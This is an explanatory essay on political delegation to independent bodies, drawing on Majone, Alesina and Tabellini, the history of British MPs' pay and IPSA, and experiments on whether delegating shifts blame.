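# Why governments give independent bodies new tasks: shifting blame, binding themselves and borrowing credibility

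## What it means to give an independent body a new task

Britain's *Parliamentary Standards Act 2009* set up an independent body to police the expenses of members of parliament, and within nine months Parliament had passed another law that gave the same body the job of setting their pay. Such decisions are common. Many central banks that once looked mainly after prices and interest rates now also watch over the stability of the financial system, and regulators take on work that nobody had in mind when they were founded. Political scientists call this delegation.

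Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define delegation as an authoritative decision, formal in public law, that moves the power to make policy from elected politicians, or offices they manage directly, to an institution outside their direct management. Because the decision must be formal, the definition excludes cases where a minister only asks a regulator for its opinion or a regulator starts acting on a matter nobody assigned to it.

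The principal is whoever holds authority and hands over a task, such as a government, a parliament or a group of states. The agent is whoever carries out the task for the principal. Both words come from economics, and Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, uses the simple example of an employer hiring an employee. The employer is short of time and knowledge, so it makes sense to pay someone who has them. But the employee has other interests, such as leisure, and does things the employer can't observe. The employer responds with rules, incentives and monitoring, none of which work perfectly. Thatcher and Stone Sweet use the term "agency loss" for the resulting gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent produces.

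An independent body is a public organisation that decides without day-to-day instructions from elected politicians or member states. Central banks, constitutional courts and most regulatory agencies fit this definition, but an ordinary department inside a ministry doesn't. Independence comes in degrees. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) scored the independence of 106 European regulators from 0 to 1, using criteria such as how long the head serves, who can dismiss the head and who controls the budget. The most independent scored 0.83. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, Selin (2013) criticises American scholars for fixating on protection from dismissal and neglecting other protections, such as funding that doesn't depend on Congress's appropriations or exemption from review by the White House budget office.

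Recent events support her complaint. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent that had stopped presidents from removing members of such agencies at will, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An agency that loses this protection may still have its own money and decide its cases without daily instructions, but its members now have a stronger reason to consider the president's wishes.

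A body's remit is the set of tasks and powers it has. This differs from its freedom of action, which Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe as a "zone of discretion". That zone consists of the powers the principal has granted, minus the instruments the principal keeps for steering or annulling the results. If a parliament added a task but also attached a ministerial veto to everything the body does, the remit would grow while the zone of discretion shrank.

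Scholars differ on whether the principal must be able to take the task back. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, so a principal who can grant it must also be able to rescind it. They admit that this power often weakens in practice. The threat of withdrawal stops being believable if the agent does crucial work that the principal can neither do alone nor give to somebody equally capable. Adding tasks may weaken the threat further, since each one plausibly makes a body a little harder to do without. The power is weakest over bodies that the political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls trustees, which hold broad, open-ended authority, sometimes over the very governments that set them up. Majone thinks comparing the relationship to that of an employer and employee is much less useful for these bodies.

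### Creating a body, adding a task, stretching a power

A legislature can create a new body. Nearly thirty American states did so between 1907 and 1922, when they set up commissions to regulate public utilities (Majone 1998, *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*). A legislature can also add a task to an existing body. And a body can stretch the powers it already has, without a new decision by anyone above it. People who worry about "mission creep" tend to treat these three events as the same, but they have different causes.

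Stretching is most familiar from the literature on courts. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point to the European Court of Justice, whose rulings enlarged its own authority and that of national judges. Germany's Federal Cartel Office, which polices competition, became much more independent of politicians than its formal position warranted. In Britain and France, by contrast, regulatory agencies gained wider powers because they appeared to be succeeding, which is much closer to addition.

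Some cases are hard to classify because the legal record shows who signed a decision but is a poor guide to who wanted it. The European Commission and the Court of Justice played a major part in making the treaties, some of which broadened their powers. The member states formally added the tasks, but the two bodies had helped to shape the text. British governments set up competition authorities expecting them to be largely symbolic, a gesture to reassure business, but the authorities came to exert considerable power.

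Most research on delegation explains why governments create independent bodies, or how much independence they grant at the start. Moschella and Pinto (2021), in *The multi-agencies dilemma of delegation*, observe that scholars have largely ignored how policymakers choose among the agencies available for a new job. Selin finds a similar habit in American work. Most scholars who describe agencies rely on the founding law, although Congress routinely amends those laws; it had amended the one for the Department of Energy more than 40 times between 1977 and her study. (The amendments need not all be additions. The law that gave the British expenses body its say over pay also abolished its functions concerning members' financial interests, according to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010).)

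Explanations of why governments create independent bodies don't fully carry over to why they give existing bodies new tasks. A government with a new task has to compare keeping it with giving it away, and compare the existing body with alternatives, which may include a new body, a different existing one or a committee of several. A motive can settle one comparison and leave the other open. For instance, a government that wants to escape an unpopular decision has a reason to give it to somebody else, but that motive does little to explain why it would choose the central bank.

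Moschella and Pinto study governments deciding whether to give a new task to a body that was already independent. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments wanted an authority to run macroprudential regulation, meaning rules such as capital buffers and borrowing limits that protect the financial system as a whole. Of the 53 countries in Moschella and Pinto's dataset, 64 percent gave the job to the central bank alone and the rest gave it to a committee of regulators. The central bank was already independent, and governments weighed that when choosing, whereas scholars usually treat independence as something a government decides when it delegates. A government designing a new body has no existing independence to weigh. Moschella and Pinto argue that a government wanting to keep some control over policy will prefer a single agency, which is easier to influence than several at once, but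 will be wary if that agency is highly independent.

### Three motives and their rivals

A government may give an independent body a task to shift blame. Some decisions anger voters whoever makes them, and a politician who hands one over can hope that they will blame the body instead. Majone quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who wrote in 1982 that legislators who delegate broadly "avoid or at best disguise their responsibility" for what follows. But Fiorina also noted that broad delegation leaves legislators less certain what rules will emerge, so cautious ones should, other things equal, prefer to delegate narrowly.

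A government may also give an independent body a new task to bind itself. Gilardi retells an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in which a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. People doubt the announcement and build houses anyway. The government then prefers to protect them, and ends up with both the houses and the defences. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that a promise that is best to make today is no longer best to keep when the time comes. Giving the decision to a body outside the government's direct control is one way to make a credible commitment, a promise others believe because breaking it has become difficult or damaging.

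A government borrows credibility when people accept a decision more readily because the body making it has a good reputation for other work. Abbott and colleagues list a similar benefit of governing through third parties, noting that states are more likely to accept assistance from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank than from a former colonial power. This motive fits giving a new task to an existing body better than creating a new body, because a new body has no track record. It might still borrow the reputations of the people appointed to it.

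Expertise is the oldest of several other reasons that compete with these. In the standard model, as Foster and Warren summarise it in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, a politician grants discretion to a bureaucrat who has information the politician lacks. Majone doubts that this is the full explanation, because elected politicians write tax law in great detail even though taxation is highly technical, and ministries can hire experts. Gilardi objects more sharply that expertise explains why a government would delegate, but not why it would choose an independent agent, over which it has less control. When a government adds a task to an existing independent body, however, expertise deserves more credit than either gives it. If the body already employs the people who understand the problem, the government may accept its independence to get its staff.

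Delegation also saves legislators time and effort. Agreement gets harder as a law becomes more specific, because everyone can see from the details who will gain and who will lose. A legislature can pass the general rule, leave the details to an agency and move on to other bills. Using an existing body saves even more work, because nobody has to design and staff a new one.

The wish to protect a policy from the next government is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from hand-tying. In Moe's version, as de Figueiredo (2001) describes it in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, a group in power doesn't own the agency it builds. If its opponents win the next election, they inherit the agency and have the legal right to wreck it. Today's winners therefore insulate the agency in advance by writing rigid procedures into law, staffing it with professionals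 who will defend their own autonomy, and limiting political oversight. These measures also reduce the winners' own control, which they accept in order to keep their opponents out.

Delegating to bind opponents can look identical from outside to a government tying its own hands, since both produce a body that politicians can't easily control. The difference is whether the government fears its opponents' future behaviour or its own. Gilardi describes delegation as "self-binding and binding others" at once. A government with a time-inconsistency problem delegates in order to bind itself. For one that fears its opponents, self-binding is a drawback, and a serious one if the government expects to be out of office only briefly, because it would then spend most of the period bound by the arrangement it created.

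Majone thinks credible commitment is probably the main reason for delegation today. He argues that blame avoidance and the saving of effort can't explain why European governments rarely delegated to independent institutions in the past but readily do so now. That objection is fair, but it also applies to credible commitment. Thatcher and Stone Sweet observe that commitment problems also existed long before the 1980s and 1990s, when delegation spread. They also warn that the reasons for any particular decision may overlap or even be the same.

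### Who wants the remit to grow

The reasons given so far are the principal-side explanations, in which a body's remit grows because those who control the remit want it to grow. In an agent-side explanation, the remit grows because the body itself seeks or takes more power.

De Figueiredo traces the agent-side view to William Niskanen, who argued in 1971 that government bureaus try to maximise their budgets and know more about their own work than the legislature does, so they can get far more money than it would ideally give them. Congress seldom held hearings or restructured agencies while budgets kept rising, which seemed to support his argument.

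A later group of scholars drew a different conclusion from the same facts. They argued that few visible interventions don't prove a lack of control, because a legislature that is reliably alerted to problems has little need to look for them. De Figueiredo reports two explanations for why officials let an agency act on its own. They may not want control, because they would rather not answer for the decision. Or they may have shaped the agency's structure, procedures and staffing so carefully beforehand that they can leave it alone. An inattentive legislature and a growing agency are therefore consistent with both groups' accounts, and observing the agency more closely won't by itself settle which is right.

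The dispute matters because the remedies differ. If the body's ambition drives the growth, the principal can restrain the body by drafting its powers more tightly, auditing it, letting courts strike down decisions outside its remit, and appointing people who don't want to expand it. These measures don't prevent growth that the principal wants. A parliament that wants to hand off an unpopular decision can assign it by statute to even the most modest regulator, and may prefer that regulator because of its reputation for modesty. Restraining an AI enforcer, a hypothetical and highly capable AI system built to enforce a short list of rules, would likewise not stop its principal from giving it new tasks. Principal-side growth needs a limit on the principal, such as a remit written into a constitution or treaty that the government of the day can't amend alone.

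## Delegating to shift blame for unpopular decisions

Blame avoidance means acting to limit the public support lost over an unpopular decision or a failure. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit for popular decisions. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", meaning that they are more sensitive to actual or possible losses than to gains. A government that takes £100 a year from one group and gives it to another of the same size should therefore expect to lose more votes than it wins. Politicians who understand this will look for decisions that could hurt them before they look for ways to earn thanks.

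Politicians who care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit can keep a dangerous question off the agenda, find a scapegoat, or abandon an unpopular position for a popular one. They can also pass the buck by letting somebody else decide. Weaver concludes that politicians will give up discretion even when keeping it would offer them important chances to claim credit.

Fiorina had described a similar manoeuvre in the US Congress nine years earlier. Legislators leave painful decisions to an agency, and when angry constituents ask their member of Congress for help, the member earns their gratitude by taking their side against the agency. Politicians do better here than in Weaver's account, because they avoid the blame and still get some credit.

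Delegation could reduce the blame ministers face in two ways. In blame shifting, the blame falls on the agency instead. In blame obfuscation, less blame arises because the matter draws less public attention. For example, an agency that sets a charge in a technical annual notice, with no debate or recorded vote, may spare ministers trouble even if no one blames the agency.

The political scientists Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Hood suggested in 2005 that scholars should separate what officeholders do before a blameworthy event from what they do afterwards, when they have to defend themselves in public. Delegation mostly belongs to the earlier period, since a minister can't blame an independent regulator for a decision unless somebody gave the regulator that decision in advance. Officeholders who must decide whether to release dangerous prisoners early, for instance, often rely on expert commissions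 so that they can point to the commission if a prisoner reoffends. Preparing this way takes foresight and the legal authority to hand the decision over.

### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers. A government faces a decision that has a 0.6 probability of being unpopular, which would do it political damage of 10. If the decision is popular, the government gains credit worth 4. Delegating halves the damage but removes all the credit. It therefore reduces expected damage by 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3.0 and expected credit by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the government delegates and is better off by 1.4.

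Delegating still leaves the government with an expected loss of 3.0, compared with 4.4 if it keeps the decision. It would lose less if it could stop the question from coming up, so delegation mainly suits decisions that somebody has to take.

Changing one number at a time is enough to make the government keep the task:

| Case | Expected saving | Expected credit lost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3.0 | 1.6 | Delegate |
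| Probability of unpopularity falls to 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Keep |
| Delegation removes only a quarter of the cost | 1.5 | 1.6 | Keep |
| Credit is worth 8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Keep |
| Unpopularity costs only 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Keep |

In the last row, which bears on Weaver's argument, voters punish a bad outcome exactly as much as they reward a good one. This government would then keep the decision, even though it will probably be unpopular. In the original case, it gains from delegating because voters punish a bad outcome more than they reward a good one.

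The least certain number is the share of blame that delegation removes, which researchers have tried to measure in experiments. With the other values unchanged, delegation must remove about 27 percent of the blame to be worthwhile for the government. If the government could keep some of the credit, as legislators do in Fiorina's account, a smaller reduction would be enough.

### Which tasks politicians give away

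*Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) models which tasks a self-interested politician would hand over to a bureaucrat. The politician wants to be re-elected, while the bureaucrat wants outsiders to think him competent, for the sake of a later career or a place in history. Each task has an outcome y = θ + a, where θ is the policymaker's ability at that task and a is his effort, which he dislikes. Nobody, including the policymaker, knows θ in advance. Voters see the outcome and re-elect the politician if it is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement. They know who is in charge of each task and judge the politician only on the tasks he has kept.

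Low effort can also stand for high rents, the economists' term for benefits that officeholders take from their position at voters' expense.

The first result is that if voters don't mind risk, the politician wins re-election with probability one half whatever he delegates. Voters might prefer a different division of tasks, but replacing him wouldn't get them one, because the challenger would have the same incentives and make the same choice. The politician therefore delegates tasks that demand effort and keeps those that yield rents, regardless of voters' welfare. He also has some reason to keep tasks in general, because voters can't punish him separately for each of two tasks, so he can work less hard at both.

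The politician always keeps control of redistribution. Suppose he has to divide a cake among three voters and needs two votes to win. He gives two voters half each and the third nothing. Those two will vote for him even if the cake is rather small, because each could expect only a third from an unknown challenger. Alesina and Tabellini think this helps to explain why politicians keep control of taxes and spending but let central banks run monetary policy. They note that fiscal policy probably has even more commitment problems than monetary policy, so if governments delegated only to solve such problems, we would expect them to have delegated both.

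To explain blame-shifting, Alesina and Tabellini add a random element ε to one task, so that y = θ + a + ε, and assume that voters dislike risk. Such voters prefer an incumbent whose ability they know to a challenger whose ability is uncertain, even if the incumbent is slightly below average. A politician who keeps the safe task gets the full benefit of this preference, because voters can work out his ability from the outcome. His advantage shrinks if he keeps the risky task, because voters can't tell bad luck from incompetence. He therefore has a reason to leave the risky task to a bureaucrat, who then serves as a scapegoat, much as Fiorina had suggested.

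Alesina and Tabellini prove that a politician faces a trade-off when deciding whether to delegate a risky policy, although their abstract says simply that politicians prefer to delegate such policies. A politician who keeps the safe task gains votes, but he has to work harder because he can no longer blame poor results on luck. Voters' dislike of risk makes him more willing to delegate the risky task but doesn't guarantee that he will.

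The model also doesn't test whether delegation shifts blame, because it assumes that voters never hold a politician responsible for a task he gave away. Alesina and Tabellini defend this assumption as reasonable and argue that the opposite extreme would be absurd. If politicians could always claim the praise and deflect the criticism, they would delegate everything, and it isn't clear who would want to be a bureaucrat.

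The two economists concede that a scapegoat sometimes serves the public. European politicians publicly complain about constraints from the European Commission that they privately welcome, and may suggest to the Commission how to word its recommendations, because the policies are necessary but nobody wants to take responsibility for them. Delegation protects politicians from blame only if it is complete. A politician who keeps the final decision can't easily blame someone else for the result, as British members of parliament (MPs) found over some forty years of arguing about their own pay.

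### Forty years of advice on MPs' pay

In the model, politicians keep tasks whose rents outweigh the trouble of collecting them. A salary that politicians set for themselves is about as clear a rent as there is, but collecting it caused MPs considerable trouble, so their pay is a less awkward case for the model than it first seems.

MPs have received a regular salary since 1911, and for many years they set it by a resolution of the House of Commons. From 1971 an independent panel, later called the Senior Salaries Review Body, gave them non-binding advice. MPs rarely approved the panel's recommendations, according to *MPs don’t decide their own pay, we do* (2021), a short history by the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which now sets the salary. Democratic Audit's *MPs pay has risen sharply since the 1970s* instead attributes the rejections to the government.

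MPs were once more willing to vote themselves large increases. In July 1992 they voted by 324 to 197 to raise their allowances by 38 percent, which was John Major's first defeat of that Parliament, according to The Independent's *Then & now*. Four years later the review body recommended raising the salary from £34,085 to £43,000, or 26 percent. Major, the prime minister, and Tony Blair, the leader of the opposition, asked MPs to settle for 3 percent. MPs refused by 317 votes to 168 and took the full amount, according to Hansard's *Members' Salaries*, the official record of the debate.

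Many MPs still wanted to be rid of the decision. In January 1996, 303 of them had signed a motion tabled by Morris (1996), *Members' and Ministers' Pay*, asking the Nolan Committee, which advised on standards in public life, to make recommendations on pay, though 15 later withdrew their names. The Independent's *Blair isolated as Labour backs pounds 10,000 rise* reported that Ann Taylor, speaking for Labour in the July debate, argued that accepting the review body's figure was "the only way to get this issue out of our hands". The resolution that set the new salary also tied later increases to senior civil service pay, so in principle MPs would never have to vote on their pay again.

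That link weakened after a change in how the civil service paid its senior staff, and the formula produced increases of 0.66 percent in 2007 and 0.28 percent in 2008. In January 2008 the government announced that it was "inappropriate" for MPs to vote on their own pay, according to the *Parliamentary Standards Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009). The government asked Sir John Baker, the retiring chairman of the review body, to find a way for them to stop.

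Baker (2008), in *Review of Parliamentary Pay and Pensions*, reported that MPs had sometimes found it embarrassing to vote for recommended rises in full. He calculated that their pay would have been nearly 8 percent higher if it had followed average public sector earnings since 1997. He also noted that this restraint had led to "some inflation of allowances" to compensate. This looks like blame obfuscation, since allowances attracted less notice than salaries at the time.

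Baker recommended linking MPs' pay to public sector earnings and adding £650 a year for three years so it could catch up. The day before the vote, Harriet Harman, the Leader of the House of Commons (2008), wrote to every MP urging them to reject both proposals, which she estimated would raise pay by 4.5 percent that year. On 3 July 2008 MPs rejected a larger rise by 196 votes to 155, as reported in the Oldham Chronicle's *Woolas helps curb MPs’ big pay rise* (2008). Instead they adopted a formula based on the pay settlements of other public sector workers. The review body would calculate the figure each year and notify the Speaker, and the increase would follow automatically. The Birmingham Post had reported that this was set to be the last time MPs could vote on their own salaries.

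In May 2009 the *Daily Telegraph* began publishing leaked details of MPs' expenses claims. The scandal was large enough that Parliament handed control of expenses to the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA) that summer, partly to help restore public confidence, as Madden (2011) describes it. The law that added pay to IPSA's remit the following April also repealed the "sunset provisions" under which parts of the 2009 law would have lapsed, according to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*.

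Before the section on pay took effect, MPs overrode their own formula, which had produced a 1 percent rise for 2011. The government was freezing the pay of public sector workers who earned more than £21,000, and on 21 March 2011 the House froze its members' pay at £65,738 for two years. Nobody forced a vote. The journalist Jonathan Isaby observed that the motion would have attracted huge media interest if the House hadn't spent the same day debating military action in Libya.

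In Hansard's *Members’ Salaries Debate* (2011), Sir George Young, by then Leader of the House, denied that MPs were overruling an independent judgement, because the previous government had devised the formula and the review body had no discretion over the result. The body's chairman had written that it would not have recommended the increase if it had been free to decide. Graham Allen, a Labour MP, replied that this was an argument for more independence. He warned that the press and public would go on undermining MPs until an authority existed whose decision never came back to the House or the government.

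Both men had a point. A formula that the House can suspend in an evening does little to protect MPs from blame, because anyone can ask them each year why they didn't suspend it. Two months later Young signed the order that brought the pay provisions into force, and on 24 May 2011 the power passed to IPSA, which Young (2011) described as "finally removing from the House any role" in setting the level of pay.

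### The rises that followed

IPSA commissioned polling, focus groups and citizens' juries and consulted twice before publishing its proposal in December 2013. It wanted to raise MPs' salaries by about 10 percent, from £67,060 to £74,000. IPSA's *MPs’ pay & pensions* presented the raise as part of a package that would also cut pension benefits, tighten expenses and abolish resettlement payments worth up to a year's salary. IPSA said the package as a whole would cost taxpayers nothing extra.

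People focused on the 10 percent figure. David Cameron, Ed Miliband and Nick Clegg, who led the three largest parties, all opposed the rise. IPSA confirmed it in July 2015 despite public opposition, citing the improved economy, and backdated it to the May election. It made one concession, linking later increases to average earnings in the public sector instead of the whole economy.

This is roughly how politicians would behave if they had delegated the decision in order to shift blame. The leaders could condemn the rise without having to stop it, while their MPs received money they hadn't voted for. Parliament could have passed a law to block the increase and didn't. But a Parliament that sincerely wanted to stay out of setting its own pay would not have blocked it either, so the episode fits more than one motive.

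In 2020, IPSA decided against any increase for the following year because of the pandemic, although its usual measure of public sector earnings had risen by 4.1 percent. In March 2025 it announced a 2.8 percent rise, to £93,904. Asked about it, the prime minister's spokesman was "not aware that MPs can accept or reject pay rises", according to GB News' *'Rewarded for failure!' MPs to receive 2.8% pay rise*. That is a much more comfortable answer than Young could give in 2011. But the headline was still about MPs, and in 2021, nearly ten years after the transfer, IPSA had published a page to explain that MPs don't decide their own pay.

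The latest award is larger. From April 2026 MPs' salary is £98,599, a rise of 5 percent, and IPSA (2026) aims to raise it to about £110,000 by the end of this Parliament. It set that figure by comparing MPs with people in other responsible public posts and with legislators in similar democracies. IPSA's chief executive, Karen Walker, told the Speaker's Committee for the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority that the comparators included a police superintendent, a chief nurse, a hospital consultant and an army colonel (*IPSA's Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27*, 2026). IPSA had last made such a comparison in 2013.

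Some of the loudest complaints came from MPs' own staff, who were furious at getting a smaller rise than their employers, as PoliticsHome's *Parliamentary Staff Furious Over MPs Getting Bigger Pay Award* (2026) reported. In a survey by the trade union Unite, they overwhelmingly rejected their offer. IPSA's chair, Richard Lloyd, had to defend the MPs' award, citing more complex casework and growing abuse of MPs, whereas in 2008 an MP who wanted a larger rise had to vote for it in public.

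### Did MPs bind themselves or help themselves?

On a generous reading, MPs bound themselves. Legislators who set their own salaries will always be suspected of overpaying themselves, and giving up the power is one way to answer that suspicion. Baker found that most MPs thought it was time to stop. They wanted the new arrangement in statute, so that a later Parliament would need new legislation to take the power back. The repeal of the sunset provisions in 2010 also fits this reading.

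A less generous reading is that MPs got rises they didn't dare to vote for. Most of the MPs Baker consulted also wanted their pay to stop eroding, and a majority hoped for early payment of the additions the review body had proposed. MPs get no credit for raising their own pay, so in terms of the illustration above, almost any reduction in blame would justify handing the decision over.

MPs' votes on their pay don't suggest that they needed protection from greed, which would have inclined them to vote themselves more than independent advisers recommended. In 1996 they voted for the recommended salary, and in 2008 for less than Baker proposed. In 2011 they refused even the 1 percent their formula had given them. The promise they had trouble keeping was to accept the going rate, and they broke it when a public pay squeeze made acceptance embarrassing. This is a form of time inconsistency, and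 curing it meant paying MPs more. Binding themselves was therefore, to a large extent, also a way to obtain rises they didn't dare to vote for.

The cynical view that MPs gave up control of their pay to get richer can be taken too far. In 2008, 155 MPs were willing to vote openly for a larger rise. MPs also had little reason to expect generosity from IPSA. They had lived with its expenses rules for a year before it took over their pay, and disliked them enough to pass a motion in December 2010 calling for a fairer and simpler scheme. Their salary then stayed at £65,738 until 2013 and rose by only 1 percent in each of the next two years.

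Ministers and backbenchers in Parliament also had different motives. An independent body appealed to backbenchers partly because it would limit the government's control over their pay. Ministers wanted small rises for MPs as an example to everyone else on the public payroll. Backbenchers resented this, and told Baker they would give up their own control only if the government lost its power to intervene too. Baker agreed, and rejected the government's preferred link to senior civil service pay because ministers decide that pay and so would have been setting MPs' salaries indirectly.

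None of this explains why the job went to IPSA. Baker had found strong support for giving it to the review body, which had decades of experience with MPs' pay and had already concluded that MPs were somewhat underpaid. MPs who cared only about escaping blame, or only about money, would have had good reason to prefer the review body. But Baker had also argued that a single body should oversee both pay and expenses, because otherwise MPs might again make up for low pay with generous allowances. Once IPSA was in charge of expenses, that was a reason to put it in charge of pay as well.

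## Whether delegation really moves the blame

Politicians may delegate to escape blame even if it doesn't work, as long as they believe it will. But if voters reliably saw through this, politicians would presumably notice, and blame avoidance would be a poor explanation for why they delegate. Researchers have looked for evidence that delegation shifts blame in games that students play for money, in surveys and in newspaper archives. Most find that it shifts some, but they differ widely on how much.

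### Students dividing money

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split of nine each for A and B and one each for two players called C. In some sessions A could instead hand the choice to B, who couldn't refuse it. One of the Cs, picked at random, could then spend a point to take away up to seven points in total from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher treat these deductions as a measure of how responsible the Cs thought each player was.

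In the main version, with 144 students, an A who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose the same split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating thus cut A's punishment by about 69 percent. The Cs still took more from an A who had delegated, and so passed up the chance to guarantee a fair split, than from a B who had merely stood by while A was unfair (0.75 points).

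The students playing A seem to have expected this. Only 17 percent of them delegated when the Cs could not punish, compared with 56 percent when they could. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a ten-round version, in which the share of As who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, and the Cs continued to spare those who delegated.

Delegating was also profitable. B chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time, and A lost 0.24 points on average when B was fair, so an A who delegated could expect

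0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points.

An A who chose the unfair split directly could expect 4.73 points, and one who chose the fair split could expect 4.80. Delegating would have earned A only 4.76 if every B had been fair, so A gained from it because some Bs were willing to make the unpopular choice. They had good reason to, since they also received nine points. Officials of independent bodies usually have no such stake. IPSA's board, for instance, doesn't collect MPs' salaries. People might be less inclined to punish an agent who gains nothing.

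In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die with a 0.4 probability of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some of the blame, though much less than delegating to a person did. It remains unclear how much blame delegating to a machine that makes decisions would shift.

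### Agents who have no real choice

Bartling and Fischbacher explain most of this pattern with a measure of responsibility based on probabilities. Suppose observers expect a share α of As to choose the unfair split themselves, a share δ to delegate, and a share β of Bs to be unfair if asked. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is α + δβ. Delegating changes it to β, and an unfair choice by B then raises it to 1. Each player's responsibility is that player's share of the total increase. If delegating raises the probability at all, A's share is

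(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ).

With the rates from the main version (α = 0.17, δ = 0.56 and β = 0.40), the probability starts at 0.394 and delegating raises it only to 0.40, so A bears about 1 percent of the responsibility. If 90 percent of Bs were unfair and the other rates stayed the same, A would bear 69 percent, and if B were certain to be unfair, A would bear all of it. Across the one-round versions in which the Cs could punish, this measure accounted for 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 percent for a measure based on the players' intentions and 21 percent for one based on how unequal the outcome was.

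The formula implies that a government gains nothing by delegating to a puppet, but people seem to be more lenient than that. In a later variant of the game, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits, so delegating ruled out any fair outcome. The recipients still punished players less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split themselves. They also punished the intermediary for choosing, although it had no fair option.

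Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, doubted that such games measured blame, because nobody had shown that the players considered an unequal split wrong. A deduction might therefore express something other than blame. Hill gave participants short stories about Congress delegating policy to an administrative agency and asked them directly how blameworthy each was. Participants blamed Congress significantly less if it had acted through an agency, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

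This is hard to reconcile with the history of MPs' pay, where an independent panel's advice gave MPs little protection. The difference may be who acted last. MPs still had to vote on the advice themselves, while in the experiments a powerless agent visibly carries out the decision. If that is right, people pay more attention to who takes the final step than to who had control. But an opposition party can try to explain who was really in control, and most experiments don't include an opposition.

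### Potholes in an imaginary town

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) found a much smaller reduction in blame for an ordinary public service, street maintenance. James and colleagues showed 1,000 people in England three photographs of badly maintained streets and asked them to imagine living there. On average, participants rated the streets' quality at 8.57 out of 100. They were then randomly divided into four groups of 250, and each group was given a different account of who managed the repairs. All were asked how much they blamed local politicians, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

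| What participants learned about street maintenance | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who manages it | 75.4 |
| Managers in a separate unit of the local government run it | 76.4 |
| A private company runs it under contract | 77.9 |
| Politicians manage it from day to day | 80.6 |

Delegating the repairs to a unit inside the local government reduced blame by 4.16 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 7.80), or about 5 percent, compared with politicians managing them directly. The hypothetical government that needed delegation to remove 27 percent of the blame would keep the task if its voters responded like these.

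No arrangement shielded politicians from blame better than telling people nothing about who ran the service. If the politicians made a mistake, it was advertising that they ran it, and delegating only undid that harm. A mayor who publicizes her role in storm preparations takes the same risk.

Part of the gap between 69 percent and 5 percent probably comes from what the researchers asked. In Zurich, A had one decision to make and could delegate all of it. Normaltown's politicians handed over only the running of the service. They still raised the taxes and decided how to organise the service, and some of the survey questions were about these things. The unit was also not an independent body, so the experiment may understate what a government could gain by delegating to one.

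James and colleagues expected the private contract to reduce blame too, but found no significant effect. They suggest that people who dislike private involvement in public services may blame politicians for hiring the company. The groups may simply have been too small to show an effect, since blame was 2.7 points lower under the contract than under the politicians. In *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2024), Walker, James and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and found that contracting out did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the original Western setting.

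### What the newspapers printed

Survey participants learn who is responsible from the researcher, but the public usually learns it from people with an interest in the answer. The press records many of these people's arguments. Political scientists studying the European Union searched seven newspapers, two each from Germany, France and Austria plus *The Guardian*, for statements that held somebody responsible for a contested EU policy. In 348 articles they found 424 statements aimed at member states or those acting for them. They compared two twelve-month periods in the euro crisis and two in the migration crisis.

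In the euro crisis, member states at first rescued indebted countries through funds they controlled. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the currency, and the bank soon announced a programme to buy government bonds. Member states had relied on Frontex, the EU's border agency, to patrol the Mediterranean, but from 2017 they increasingly relied on Libya's coast guard, to which the EU gave money, equipment and training.

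| | Euro rescue: governments' own funds | Euro rescue: central bank | Borders: Frontex | Borders: Libya's coast guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of blame | 112 | 89 | 164 | 59 |
| Share aimed at governments | 62% | 34% | 38% | 31% |
| Share aimed at the central bank | 8% | 43% | – | – |
| Share aimed at Libya | – | – | 1% | 31% |

The euro figures show blame shifting from governments to the bank, although the decline in the total was not statistically significant. Statements against governments fell from 69 to 30, so governments' share did not shrink merely because more people attacked the bank. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, criticised the bank, as did some opposition politicians who might have been expected to attack the government.

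In the border case, the governments' share of the blame barely changed, and the difference isn't statistically significant. But the number of statements blaming anyone fell by nearly two thirds, which is an example of blame obfuscation. The newspapers kept reporting the suffering of migrants, but more often as something that happened in Libya, without holding anyone responsible. Governments seldom blamed the Libyans. They had little need to, because the opposition wasn't blaming the governments much either, and raising the subject might have started an argument.

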